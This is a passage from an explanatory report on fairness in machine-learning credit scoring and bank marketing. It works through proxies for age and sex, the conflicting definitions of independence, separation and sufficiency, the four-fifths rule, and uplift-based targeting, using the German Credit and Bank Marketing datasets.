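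Comparing clients under 25 with everyone else avoids mixing young and old, and Singh and colleagues found large differences in subscription rates using this split. The drawback is that the younger group is small.

Splitting clients at the median age avoids very small groups but hides the young clients. In the September to December data of Singh and colleagues, clients under 25 would make up about 4% of the younger half. If all other clients subscribed at the same rate, the subscription rate would be about 20.6% in the younger half and 19% in the older half, a difference of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 38 between clients under 25 and everyone else.

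Marital status divides clients more evenly. Le Quy and colleagues count 27,214 married clients and 17,997 unmarried ones. The unmarried group again mixes people in different situations, from those who never married to those who divorced or lost a spouse. A 23-year-old who has never married and a 70-year-old widow are both in this group, so part of any gap between married and unmarried clients may be due to age.

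Job is a less obvious choice of protected attribute. Simson and colleagues list profession among the attributes researchers have treated as protected, but it appears in none of the human rights and anti-discrimination texts they surveyed. A bank would also have an ordinary commercial reason to consider a client's job when selling savings products.

Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram that links columns when one helps to predict another. They found no effect of age or marital status on subscriptions, but a missing link in such a network is poor evidence that two groups have the same outcomes. The method penalises complicated diagrams, so it can omit a real link that adds little to the overall fit. Their network for German Credit, for example, leaves age unconnected to repayment, despite the gap between 42% and 27% that they report for the same borrowers. In the subscription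 network, the outcome depended directly on the month, the length of the call and the result of the previous campaign.

### What remains after a column is deleted

A bank that wants to treat young and old applicants alike might delete the age column before training its classifier, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. Two applicants who differ only in age will then get the same score, but young and old people as groups may still get different results, because other columns contain information about age.

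A column that indirectly reveals a trait such as age, sex or race is called a proxy. Le Quy and colleagues give the example of American zip codes, which can reveal race because people of different races often live in different areas. German Credit has several likely proxies for age. A 20-year-old can hardly have worked for the same employer for seven years, and has had less time than a 50-year-old to build up savings. Someone who lives rent-free may be living with their parents. The telephone column records whether the borrower had a landline in their own name, so a young person who used the family telephone would count as having none. A married woman whose husband had registered the line might also count as having none, which would make the column a proxy for sex as well. In Bank Marketing, the job categories include "student" and "retired", which are strong indicators of age.

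A rule based on employment shows how this affects decisions. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has no job or has been with their employer for a year or less. In German Credit, the rule would refuse 141 of the 700 reliable borrowers. The Hamburg table doesn't divide them by age, so suppose that 55 of them were 25 or under. The bank would then accept 55 of the 110 reliable young borrowers, or 50%, and 504 of the 590 reliable older ones, or 85%. These rates would differ by 35 percentage points even if the bank didn't know anyone's age.

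No single column has to reveal very much, because a classifier can combine weak clues. In German Credit the odds that a borrower is 25 or under are 190 to 810, a probability of 19%. Suppose that a short time in the job, no savings and no telephone are each twice as common among young borrowers as among older ones. If the three are otherwise unrelated, a borrower with all of them has odds of

(190 / 810) × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1.88

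which is a probability of 65%. In practice the clues overlap, since people with new jobs often lack savings whatever their age, so the true figure would be lower. But a classifier trained on 19 other columns has many more clues than these three.

Gupta and colleagues provide a case in which deleting the column would achieve nothing at all. They generated artificial loan applicants from a set of equations, with gender G coded as 0 or 1. The equation for income is

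income = −4 + 0.1 × age + 2G + G × education + noise

Education in this model ranges from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so applicants with G = 1 earn about 2 units more than others of the same age. Savings rise by 1.5 units for each unit of positive income, which widens the difference. Applicants with G = 0 also ask for loans 2 units larger and 5 units longer, before any effect of savings on the loan amount.

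In this example, whether an applicant repays depends only on income, savings, the loan amount and its duration. A classifier that has those four columns therefore loses no useful information when the analyst deletes gender, and it still gives lower scores on average to applicants with G = 0. Real data are rarely this tidy, but the example shows that a gap can persist when gender has no direct influence on repayment and the classifier doesn't use it.

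Le Quy and colleagues warn that also deleting the proxies, meaning every column related to a protected attribute, could leave too little information for useful predictions. In German Credit, 17% of borrowers with savings of at least 1,000 DM had bad loans, compared with 36% of those with no known savings. A bank that deleted the savings column because young people have less saved would lose one of its better predictors of repayment, including among the young.

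Removing age from the data can harm the people it is meant to protect. A short time in a job may be normal for a borrower of 22 but a warning sign for one of 50. If 70% of young borrowers with new jobs repay but only 50% of older ones do, a classifier that uses age can score them at 70% and 50%. Without age, it has to give both groups one score between the two, so the young borrowers look riskier than they are.

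A bank also needs the protected column to test whether its decisions are unequal. It can withhold the column from the classifier and still keep it for this test. The public versions of Bank Marketing leave out the clients' sex. A classifier trained on the public file could use job, education and account balance to select men for calls more often than women, and an analyst with only that file could not detect it.

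## Three definitions of equal treatment in lending, and why they conflict

An analyst who knows each borrower's group still has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, sort most of them into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. Each family corresponds to a different complaint about a lender, and a bank usually can't address all three at once.

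### Three complaints

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the bank accepts an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and S is the score. P(D = 1 | young) is the share of young applicants the bank accepts.

Suppose a young applicant complains that the bank hardly ever lends to people their age. The matching definition is independence, which requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | young) = P(D = 1 | older)

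This formula does not include repayment. A milder version compares only people who look similar to a lender. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) calls this version conditional statistical parity and applies it to people in the same risk class, with similar incomes, job tenure and credit histories.

Another young applicant says that they would have repaid, and that the bank makes this mistake more often with the young. Separation requires the bank to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

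P(D = 1 | Y = 1, young) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, older)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, young) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, older)

The top line compares true positive rates and the bottom line compares false positive rates.

A third applicant has a score of 70% and points out that young people with that score repay more often than older people with the same score. The bank's number therefore understates how reliable the young are. Sufficiency rules this out by requiring, for every score s,

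P(Y = 1 | S = s, young) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, older)

Sufficiency can also apply to decisions. Accepted people must then repay at the same rate in both groups, and refused people must be equally likely to have repaid if the bank had lent to them. Many papers check only the accepted people, by comparing positive predictive values. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this weaker condition predictive parity and warns that a score can satisfy sufficiency but fail predictive parity. For example, if a bank requires an 80% predicted chance of repayment, and the accepted young people all have a correct score of 82% while the accepted older people all have one of 95%, the positive predictive values differ by 13 percentage points.

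### The conflict in German Credit

The formula for the positive predictive value in the first section already contains the conflict. In a group with base rate b and positive predictive value v, the ratio of accepted people who don't repay to those who do is

FPR × (1 − b) / (TPR × b) = (1 − v) / v

and therefore

FPR = TPR × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same positive predictive value, everything on the right is equal except b / (1 − b). The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate.

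In the University of Hamburg's figures for German Credit, 110 of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under repaid, and 590 of the 810 older borrowers did. The base rates (b) are 57.9% and 72.8%, so b / (1 − b) is 1.375 for the younger group and 2.68 for the older group. The left half of the table shows a classifier with a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80% in both groups. The right half uses the example classifier from the first section, which accepted 90% of borrowers who repaid and 40% of those who did not, and assumes the same rates in both age groups.

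| | Equal predictive values: 25 or under | Equal predictive values: over 25 | Equal error rates: 25 or under | Equal error rates: over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repaid | 88 | 472 | 99 | 531 |
| Accepted, did not repay | 22 | 118 | 32 | 88 |
| Acceptance rate | 57.9% | 72.8% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 27.5% | 53.6% | 40% | 40% |
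| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 75.6% | 85.8% |

With equal predictive values, older applicants who would default are about twice as likely to get a loan as young applicants who would default. Equal error rates remove that gap, but young borrowers then default more often than older borrowers (24.4% against 14.2%). Neither classifier accepts the two groups at the same rate.

Better predictions would not equalize the acceptance rates. A bank that knew who would repay would accept 110 young borrowers and 590 older ones, satisfying separation and sufficiency but not independence. To lend to 70% of each group, it would have to accept 23 young people it knew would default and refuse 23 older people it knew would repay.

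### When the definitions can hold together

Chouldechova derived the equation above for COMPAS, the risk score for criminal defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal predictive values meant unequal error rates.

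Her result is that when base rates differ, a classifier with equal positive predictive values can't also have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The equation leaves one practical exception. If v is 1, meaning that every accepted borrower repays, the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates. (The other exception is a bank that accepts only people who default.)

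A cautious bank could meet this exception without predicting perfectly. Suppose it accepted 66 of the 110 reliable young borrowers, 354 of the 590 reliable older ones, and nobody else. In both groups, the true positive rate would be 60% and the false positive rate would be zero. But 35% of the refused young borrowers would have repaid, compared with 52% of the refused older ones. The decisions would therefore violate the full version of sufficiency.

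Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a result about scores rather than decisions, so changing the threshold can't avoid it. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay, whichever group they belong to.
- People who repay have the same average score in both groups.
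- People who do not repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the available information predicts every outcome with certainty. A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate b. Let y be the average score of people who repay and x the average for those who do not. Then b = by + (1 − b)x, which rearranges to

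b × (1 − y) = (1 − b) × x

For the young borrowers in German Credit, this gives x = 1.375 × (1 − y), and for the older ones, x = 2.68 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone who repays has a score of 100% and everyone who defaults has a score of 0%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conflict remains when the three conditions only have to hold approximately. As the allowed violations shrink towards zero, the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer's judgement.

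Independence also conflicts with the other two definitions when base rates differ. A group's acceptance rate is TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b), where b is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their acceptance rates match only when TPR = FPR, which means the classifier does no better than random selection. Equal acceptance rates can coexist with equal positive predictive values. For example, the bank could accept half of each age group, and 80% of those accepted could repay in each (76 of 95 young borrowers and 324 of 405 older ones). But only 36% of the refused young borrowers would have repaid, against 66% of the refused older ones. The repayment rates of refused borrowers can't also match, because a group's base rate is the weighted average of the repayment rates of its accepted and refused members.

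### Wrong refusals and wrong loans

A bank can't satisfy all three definitions at once, and *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) recommends that it choose separation.

1. The purpose of anti-discrimination law in lending is to give all groups an equal opportunity for financial well-being.
2. A bank can harm applicants in two ways. Someone wrongly refused misses an opportunity, while someone who gets a loan they can't repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow later. The wrong loan can do more damage than the wrong refusal.
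3. Groups may differ in their ability to repay, and historically disadvantaged groups typically include more people who can't.
4. Equal acceptance rates would therefore lead to more defaults in a disadvantaged group and could widen the financial gap. This counts against independence.
5. Equal positive predictive values allow a bank to refuse reliable people more often in one group than in another. Most learning algorithms also come close to sufficiency without any special effort, so adopting it would largely endorse the present distribution of loans, which earlier studies suggest is unfair.
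6. Separation allows acceptance rates to differ while keeping both kinds of mistake equally common in each group. It is therefore the best of the three.

The last step is the weak one, because Premise 2 depends on how much each mistake harms the applicant, and the formula for separation does not include those harms. Wilms and Heitz (2026) point out in *Fairness vs Performance* that the usual measures, including true and false positive rates, implicitly treat acceptance as equally good for people who repay and people who default, which contradicts Premise 2.

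Wilms and Heitz instead assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome, then compare the average value each group receives. Suppose a loan is worth 1 point to a borrower who repays it and −2 points to one who does not, and a refusal is worth 0. Under the classifier with equal error rates in the table, young borrowers average 0.18 points (99 − 64, divided by 190) and older borrowers average 0.44. Under the classifier with equal predictive values, the averages are 0.23 and 0.29. With these made-up values, the classifier that satisfies separation produces a larger gap between the groups and leaves young borrowers worse off. Other values would give different results, but a lender who accepts premise 2 has to choose some values before concluding that separation is best.

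Kozodoi and colleagues also support their choice with an experiment. They applied eight methods for improving fairness to seven credit datasets, including German Credit and the Taiwanese data, and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. Models that ranked well on independence also ranked well on separation, with a correlation of 0.95. They conclude that a lender needs only one of the two measures.

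Part of this agreement probably comes from how they measured separation. Their measure is

½ × |(difference in false positive rates) + (difference in true positive rates)|

with both differences taken in the same direction. An acceptance rate is also a weighted sum of the true and false positive rates, so the two measures overlap by construction. Opposite gaps also cancel out. If a classifier accepted 70% of reliable young borrowers and 50% of unreliable ones, against 80% and 40% for older borrowers, it would make both kinds of mistake more often with the young, yet the measure would be zero. Nor does a high correlation mean that both gaps can vanish together, which the arithmetic above rules out for any useful classifier when base rates differ.

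Separation can also lead a bank to treat applicants with the same chance of repaying differently. Wilms and Heitz prove that a bank maximizes profit at a given level of fairness by applying a threshold to each person's probability of repaying, and that this threshold may differ between groups. A bank might then accept a young applicant with a 72% chance of repaying and refuse an older one with the same chance. In one of their experiments, even a model without access to the protected attribute used proxies to learn thresholds that differed by group.

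### The cases for sufficiency and independence

Kleinberg and colleagues give the main reason for wanting sufficiency. If a score of 70% means a 60% chance of repayment for one group and an 80% chance for another, a loan officer who knows this has an incentive to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. When sufficiency holds, the officer has no such incentive, because knowing an applicant's group adds nothing to what the score already shows about repayment.

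Positive predictive values are also more practical, because they involve only people who got loans, so a bank can calculate them from its own records. A true positive rate requires knowing how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the bank can't observe because of selective labels.

The best objection is that equal predictive values don't measure how many reliable people a bank turns away. In German Credit, a bank could accept 50 young borrowers, of whom 40 repaid, and the 590 older borrowers in the left half of the table, of whom 472 repaid. The positive predictive value would be 80% in both groups, but the bank would accept only 36% of the reliable young borrowers, compared with 80% of the reliable older ones.

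Aiming for equal predictive values can also lead to strange decisions. If accepted older borrowers repay more often than accepted young ones, a bank can close the gap by replacing its safest older borrowers with riskier ones. Wilms and Heitz cite earlier work proving that the most profitable way to equalise predictive values can involve choosing a group's less reliable members over its more reliable ones.

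Independence is easiest to defend when the recorded outcomes can't be trusted, because it doesn't use them. An analyst can therefore calculate it for every applicant, including those the bank refused. Chouldechova considers it well suited to jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. In lending, the best objection is premise 4 of the argument above, that when one group of applicants repays less reliably, a bank can equalise acceptance rates only by making more bad loans to that group or by refusing more applicants from the other group who would have repaid.

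### When past exclusion caused the gap

That objection takes the difference in base rates as given. Suppose banks refused to lend to group B for decades, leaving fewer of its members with savings than in group A. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In both groups, 90% of applicants with savings would repay, as would 50% of those without. But 750 applicants in group A have savings and only 250 in group B do, so the base rates of repayment are 80% and 60%. The bank ignores group membership and lends to every applicant who has savings.

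| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 750 | 250 |
| Acceptance rate | 75% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 84% | 38% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 6% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 50% | 50% |

Sufficiency is fully satisfied even though the bank lends to group B a third as often, because of conditions that earlier banks created. This is the strongest evidence for the complaint by Kozodoi and colleagues that an unfair status quo can satisfy sufficiency. Independence and separation both reveal the gap.

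Neither separation nor independence provides an easy remedy. A lender could achieve separation by lending to 421 of the 750 people with savings in group A, and to everyone with savings plus 118 people without in group B. The true positive rate would then be about 47% in both groups and the false positive rate about 21%. But this would equalize the rates mostly by refusing 329 people with savings in group A, and about half of the 118 extra borrowers in group B would default. A lender could achieve independence and keep the total at 1,000 loans by giving 500 to each group. Group B would then get 250 extra loans, of which 125 would not be repaid.

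Whether those extra loans would repair the damage depends on what happens to the borrowers. A successful loan might help someone build savings, while a default might exclude them from credit for longer. All three definitions describe a single round of decisions, so an analyst would need evidence about later rounds to choose between them. Kozodoi and colleagues also call for research into long-term effects.

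The gap might instead come from errors in the records. Suppose 800 people in each group would repay, but hostile staff wrongly recorded 200 of the reliable people in group B as bad. A classifier that reproduced these records perfectly would accept 800 people from group A and 600 from group B. It would satisfy separation and sufficiency, because it would make no errors in either group when measured against the records, but it would refuse 200 reliable people. It would violate only independence, with acceptance rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

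An analyst therefore has to know why base rates differ before choosing a definition. The German Credit file can't show how much of the 15-point gap between the age groups reflects whom the bank chose to accept. Reporting acceptance rates, predictive values and both error rates is safer than relying on any one of them.

### The four-fifths rule

Many papers use a looser version of independence, in which one group's acceptance rate must be at least 80% of the other's. This rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other US federal agencies adopted for hiring and promotion. Hurlin and colleagues trace the rule correctly, but Kozodoi and colleagues attribute it to the American law on equal credit opportunity.

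The four-fifths rule, as codified in the text published by the EEOC (2024), allows exceptions. Federal agencies will "generally" treat a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Even if adverse impact is proven, an employer can justify a selection test by showing that it is valid for the job.

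The classifier with equal predictive values accepts 57.9% of young borrowers and 72.8% of older ones, a ratio of 0.795, so it narrowly fails the rule. The sample is small enough that accepting one more young borrower would raise the ratio to 0.802, which would pass. The guidelines would not cover this comparison even in hiring, because they exclude duties under the American law on age discrimination in employment.

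The rule's standing in employment has also weakened. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations on July 31, 2026, after a Justice Department opinion that their approach to disparate impact conflicts with the underlying statute. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. A credit paper that uses 80% as its pass mark borrows a convention from hiring and should justify the number on other grounds.

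### Individual errors and the effort of reapplying

Group averages can hide unfairness to particular people. Individual fairness means treating similar applicants similarly. Someone must decide what counts as similar, for instance whether a short time in a job means the same at 22 as at 50.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, measure how far each person's score was from the actual outcome, rank these errors, and test whether their distribution differs between protected groups. The test uses the scores directly, so its result does not depend on the bank's threshold, whereas comparisons of acceptance or error rates can change when the threshold moves. They tried four types of model on American mortgage applications and found that the error distributions differed between groups for all of them.

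Such a difference can arise without any fault in the model, because outcomes are harder to predict in some groups. If a model gave every borrower in German Credit their age group's base rate as a score, the average error would be 0.49 for the young and 0.40 for the rest. The error would be larger for the young because their base rate is closer to 50%.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) compares the average effort refused applicants in each group would need to get accepted. It defines effort as the smallest weighted amount of change that would reverse the refusal. One version of the measure treats each change separately, while another allows for knock-on effects, such as a higher income reducing an applicant's debt ratio.

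In the logistic regression from the first section, a threshold of 80% corresponds to a total z of 1.39. A refused applicant with a score of 75% has a z of 1.10 and needs another 0.29, while one with a score of 60% has a z of 0.41 and needs another 0.98. If every extra 100 DM in savings added 0.1 to z, these applicants would need to save about 290 DM and 980 DM more, respectively. Two groups could therefore have identical acceptance rates even if refused members of one group typically needed more than three times as much in additional savings as those of the other.

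In real mortgage data, Fang and colleagues found that refused women needed more effort to qualify than refused men, even when a model satisfied the standard group definitions. Penalising this gap during training more than halved it, with modest changes in the model's predictions. Average effort is risky as a target on its own because it covers only refused applicants. A bank could lower the average for women by refusing some who had narrowly qualified, since they would need only small improvements to qualify again.

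## Fairness in choosing whom to market to

The definitions in the previous section treat acceptance as a benefit, which is reasonable for loans because people apply for them. People don't apply for sales calls, so a bank that calls one group more often can favour or burden that group, depending on how the calls affect the people who answer them.

### Three ways to harm a customer

A bank can leave people out of an offer they would have found useful. Lu, Simester and Zhu (2023), in *Optimizing Scalable Targeted Marketing Policies with Constraints*, cite the case of an online job advertisement that was meant to be gender-neutral. The algorithm that delivered it was optimizing cost-effectiveness, and it showed the advertisement to more men than women. This kind of exclusion is harder to notice than a refused loan, because people who never see an offer don't know they missed it. (When the product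 is credit, the law may also limit marketing that discourages some groups from applying, as a later section explains.)

A bank can also press people to buy a product that doesn't suit them, such as a term deposit for someone who may soon need the money. Le Quy and colleagues report that the lowest account balance in the Bank Marketing dataset is €8,019 overdrawn, and that the bank contacted at least one client 63 times in a single campaign. A client contacted that often would probably have preferred a lower score.

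Finally, a bank can make an offer to everyone but give some people worse terms, such as a lower interest rate on the same deposit. Researchers can't detect this with Bank Marketing because it has no column for the rate each client was offered.

Comparing call rates doesn't show which group is harmed. Suppose a bank selling a deposit calls half of its pensioners and a fifth of its working-age clients. Working-age clients are missing out if the deposit is a good deal, but if it is a bad one, pensioners are two and a half times as likely to be pressured to buy it.

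Error rates are also an ambiguous measure of harm. A false positive in lending usually hurts the borrower, but in marketing it means that someone loses a few minutes declining an offer. A true positive in marketing is someone who subscribes, and the usual measures count that as a success even if the deposit was a bad choice for the customer.

One solution is to assign a value to each outcome, as Wilms and Heitz do for loans. Suppose a suitable deposit is worth 10 points to the client, an unsuitable one −20, and an unwanted call −1. If the bank calls 100 pensioners and 30 subscribe, 10 of them to unsuitable deposits, the group's total is 200 − 200 − 70 = −70 points. If it calls 100 working-age clients and 12 subscribe, all to suitable deposits, the total is 120 − 88 = 32. The pensioners subscribe more often, but calling more people like them would do further harm. Bank Marketing doesn't record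 whether a deposit suited the client, so an analyst would need other data to fill in these values.

### Customers who would have bought anyway

Even when an offer is good for everyone, a call helps only if it changes what the customer does. A propensity model predicts how likely each customer is to buy, while an uplift model predicts how much a call would raise that likelihood. The two models can rank the same customers in opposite orders, as in the made-up example of Ana and Rui.

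| | Ana | Rui |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying if the bank calls | 40% | 15% |
| Chance of buying if it doesn't | 38% | 3% |
| Uplift | 2 points | 12 points |
| Average gain from a €5 call, if a deposit earns €100 | −€3 | €7 |

A bank that used a propensity model and had time for only one call would phone Ana and lose money on average. In the first section's example, any score above 5% justified a call because we assumed that nobody would subscribe without being called. In general, a call at these prices makes money only if the uplift is above 5 percentage points.

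The choice between a propensity model and an uplift model also affects fairness. Suppose older clients resemble Ana and younger clients resemble Rui. A propensity model would direct most calls to older clients, and each younger client it passed over would be 12 percentage points less likely to get the deposit than if called. An uplift model would call the younger clients instead. Comparing call rates would then suggest that the model was unfair to older clients, although missing a call would lower each one's chance of getting the deposit by only 2 points.

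However, high uplift doesn't prove that a call is good for the person who receives it. Rui may have needed only a reminder about a useful product, or he may find it hard to refuse a persuasive agent. An uplift model can't distinguish these cases, and if the second is common, it will direct calls to the people who are easiest to pressure.

### Why Bank Marketing can't measure uplift

Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without a call. *Causal machine learning reveals heterogeneous effects of loss versus gain framing*, which analyses field experiments on retirement savings, describes the standard solution. If chance decides who receives a treatment, the average uplift for people with attributes x is

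uplift(x) = E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

Here Y is the outcome, and T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest. For a phone campaign, the formula gives the subscription rate among people the bank called minus the rate among similar people it randomly chose not to call.

In Bank Marketing, the column for contacts during the current campaign starts at 1, so T is 1 in every row and the file has no data for the second term, the subscription rate without a call. The file therefore can't show which age group had the larger uplift. In the January to August data that Singh and colleagues used, 18.75% of clients under 25 subscribed, compared with 11.1% of older ones. If 1% of each group would have subscribed without a call, the uplift was larger for the younger clients (17.75 points against 10.1). If the rates without a call would have been 16% for the younger clients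 and 3% for the older ones, the uplift was larger for the older clients (8.1 points against 2.75).

Comparing clients who received one call with those who received several doesn't solve the problem. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the bank often had to contact a client more than once to learn whether the client would subscribe. Someone who agrees on the first call doesn't need a second, so clients who were called many times may have been more hesitant. The subscription rate could therefore fall with each extra call even if every call made the client more likely to subscribe.

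A randomised experiment would measure the average uplift but wouldn't identify which individuals changed their minds. This makes it hard to apply separation, which for uplift would mean reaching the same share of persuadable people in each group. Among 100 customers like Rui, 15 buy if the bank calls and 3 buy if it doesn't. The number of persuadable customers is therefore between 12, if calls put nobody off, and 15, if calls put off all 3 who would otherwise have bought. For 100 customers like Ana, the same reasoning gives a range of 2 to 40. An analyst can narrow these ranges only by assuming something about how many people a call puts off.

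### Sharing out a fixed number of calls

In lending, the simple threshold formula from the first section depends only on the profit and loss from a loan, so one applicant's result doesn't affect another's. A call centre with time for 2,000 calls instead sets its threshold at the 2,000th-highest score. If the bank gains 500 new clients with very high scores, 500 existing clients drop off the list although nothing about them has changed.

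The table below shows what this means for a bank with 10,000 clients, with the same age split as the Bank Marketing dataset. The other figures are made up. If the bank called everyone, 956 of the 9,560 clients aged 25 to 60 (10%) and 132 of the 440 younger or older clients (30%) would subscribe.

| | Highest scores | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to clients aged 25–60 | 1,760 | 1,912 | 1,880 |
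| Calls to other clients | 240 | 88 | 120 |
| Share called, 25–60 | 18.4% | 20% | 19.7% |
| Share called, others | 54.5% | 20% | 27.3% |
| Subscribers reached, 25–60 | 478 (50%) | 497 (52%) | 493 (52%) |
| Subscribers reached, others | 106 (80%) | 53 (40%) | 68 (52%) |
| Total subscriptions | 584 | 550 | 561 |

If a bank can call 2,000 of its 10,000 clients, equal selection rates require it to call 20% of each group, so it can use the model only to choose whom to call within each group. Equal true positive rates require the bank to reach the same share of likely subscribers in each group, which allows more calls to the group that subscribes more often.

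Equalizing the selection rates moves 152 calls from the small group to the large one. Likely subscribers in the small group become half as likely to get a call, while those in the large group gain only 2 percentage points. If the deposit is a useful offer, 53 people lose it and 19 others gain it. If the calls are mostly a nuisance, the change just shifts the nuisance to other people.

A bank that ranks all its clients at once can equalize selection rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. In *Decision-centric fairness*, De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues (2025) consider firms with changing budgets that decide about customers one at a time. Their thresholds keep changing too, and retraining the model for each new threshold can be impractical.

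They propose training the model to give both groups similar scores, but only above τ, the lowest threshold the firm might realistically use. One of their measures of the remaining gap is

∫ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx, from x = τ to x = 1

where F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of each group scoring x or less. At a threshold of x, the difference between these shares is also the difference in selection rates, so the integral adds up the gaps over every threshold the firm might use. A bank that never calls more than a fifth of its clients can ignore differences among the lowest scores. Forcing those scores to match as well could make the model's predictions worse without changing any decision.

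### Which age group does the classifier favour?

Selective labels are probably a smaller problem in Bank Marketing than in German Credit, so an analyst can simulate a smaller campaign and count the subscribers it would have missed.

Clients under 25 or over 60 subscribe more often than those in between, so a propensity model tends to select them for calls. In German Credit, by contrast, young borrowers default more often, so a classifier tends to refuse them. Researchers who carry over the assumption that the young need protection will therefore protect a group that already gets more calls. *Fairness Constraints* (2015) instead treats clients aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. That fits the data if a call is a benefit, but if calls are a burden, clients under 25 or over 60 need protection.

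Kingsman (2021), in *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms*, measured the gap with a logistic regression that was 91% accurate on Bank Marketing. Selection rates for the two age groups differed by 21.7 percentage points and true positive rates by 17.7. Kingsman doesn't say which group had the higher rates, but if the groups were the usual ones, the model must have selected the smaller group, clients under 25 or over 60, more often. If it had instead favoured clients aged 25 to 60 by that much, it would have selected more than a fifth of all clients. Only about 12% subscribe, so even if it had found every subscriber, it would have made more mistakes than Kingsman reports.

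Kingsman then searched for models in which the groups' selection rates, true positive rates and overall error rates each differed by at most one percentage point. Meeting all three conditions reduced accuracy by about 24%, to roughly 70% or a little less. Predicting "no" for everyone would be 88% accurate and satisfy the first two conditions perfectly.

The third condition explains much of the damage. For a group with base rate b and selection rate s, the share of wrong predictions is

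error rate = b + s − 2 × TPR × b

If two groups have the same selection rate and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their error rates can match only when the true positive rate is 50%. The model then has to miss half of the subscribers in each group, even if it could identify more of them. A bank has little reason to accept this, since an unwanted call and a missed offer count equally in the overall error rate. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to the loss a sensible fairness rule would cause.

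Finer age groups don't necessarily give better protection. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) divided Bank Marketing's clients into five equal groups by age and required each group's selection rate to be within 2 percentage points of the overall rate. Clients outside the 25–60 range make up 4.4% of the dataset, so they can fill at most 22% of any group. A model could select nearly all the clients under 25 and still meet this requirement, provided it selected few of the slightly older people grouped with them.

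### Tests of fair targeting

Research on fair targeting usually needs randomised experiments, so it has developed mostly outside the public banking datasets. *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)* (Ascarza and Israeli, 2022) adapts a method that finds groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. BEAT uses only the differences unrelated to protected attributes, so that a firm can personalise its offers and still share them out evenly. The paper tests BEAT in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

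BEAT's weakness is that it also discards differences that matter to customers. If Ana and Rui responded differently only because of their ages, BEAT would not rank Rui ahead of Ana, even though he would gain more from the call.

Lu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with an American chain of membership warehouse stores. In 2015 the chain randomly assigned about 2.4 million households to receive one of five mailed promotions or nothing, and tracked the profit from each household for a year. Lu and colleagues used the results to predict how much each promotion would add to profit, then chose promotions for 2,065,758 households, subject to limits on the number of mailings and on differences between 229 zip codes.

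The fairness limits made the problem far harder to solve. The paper's algorithm took 228 seconds with only the limits on volume, but about 63 hours with only the limits on differences between zip codes. Three standard methods ran out of memory with the zip code limits. Every zip code must be compared with every other one for each promotion, which can require 261,060 constraints.

Choosing promotions household by household earned $23.30 more per 100 households than giving everyone in a zip code the same treatment. Both policies were subject to the same limits, so this difference measures the value of personalisation, not the cost of fairness. The profit estimates may be too high, because Lu and colleagues evaluated the policies on the same data they had used to make the predictions.

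The study compared zip codes because firms seldom know a customer's race. This is practical, but a firm could send the same share of discounts to every zip code and still send most of them to white households within each one.

Even a model trained on a randomised experiment can misjudge how a whole group responds to marketing. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that the average of a model's individual predictions doesn't always match the effect that the experiment found for the group. Suppose a model predicts that calling clients under 25 raises their subscription rate by an average of 4 percentage points, but in the experiment 14% of those called subscribed, compared with 8% of those not called. The true increase is then about 6 points, and a bank that only calls clients with a predicted increase of at least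 5 points would wrongly pass over many young clients.

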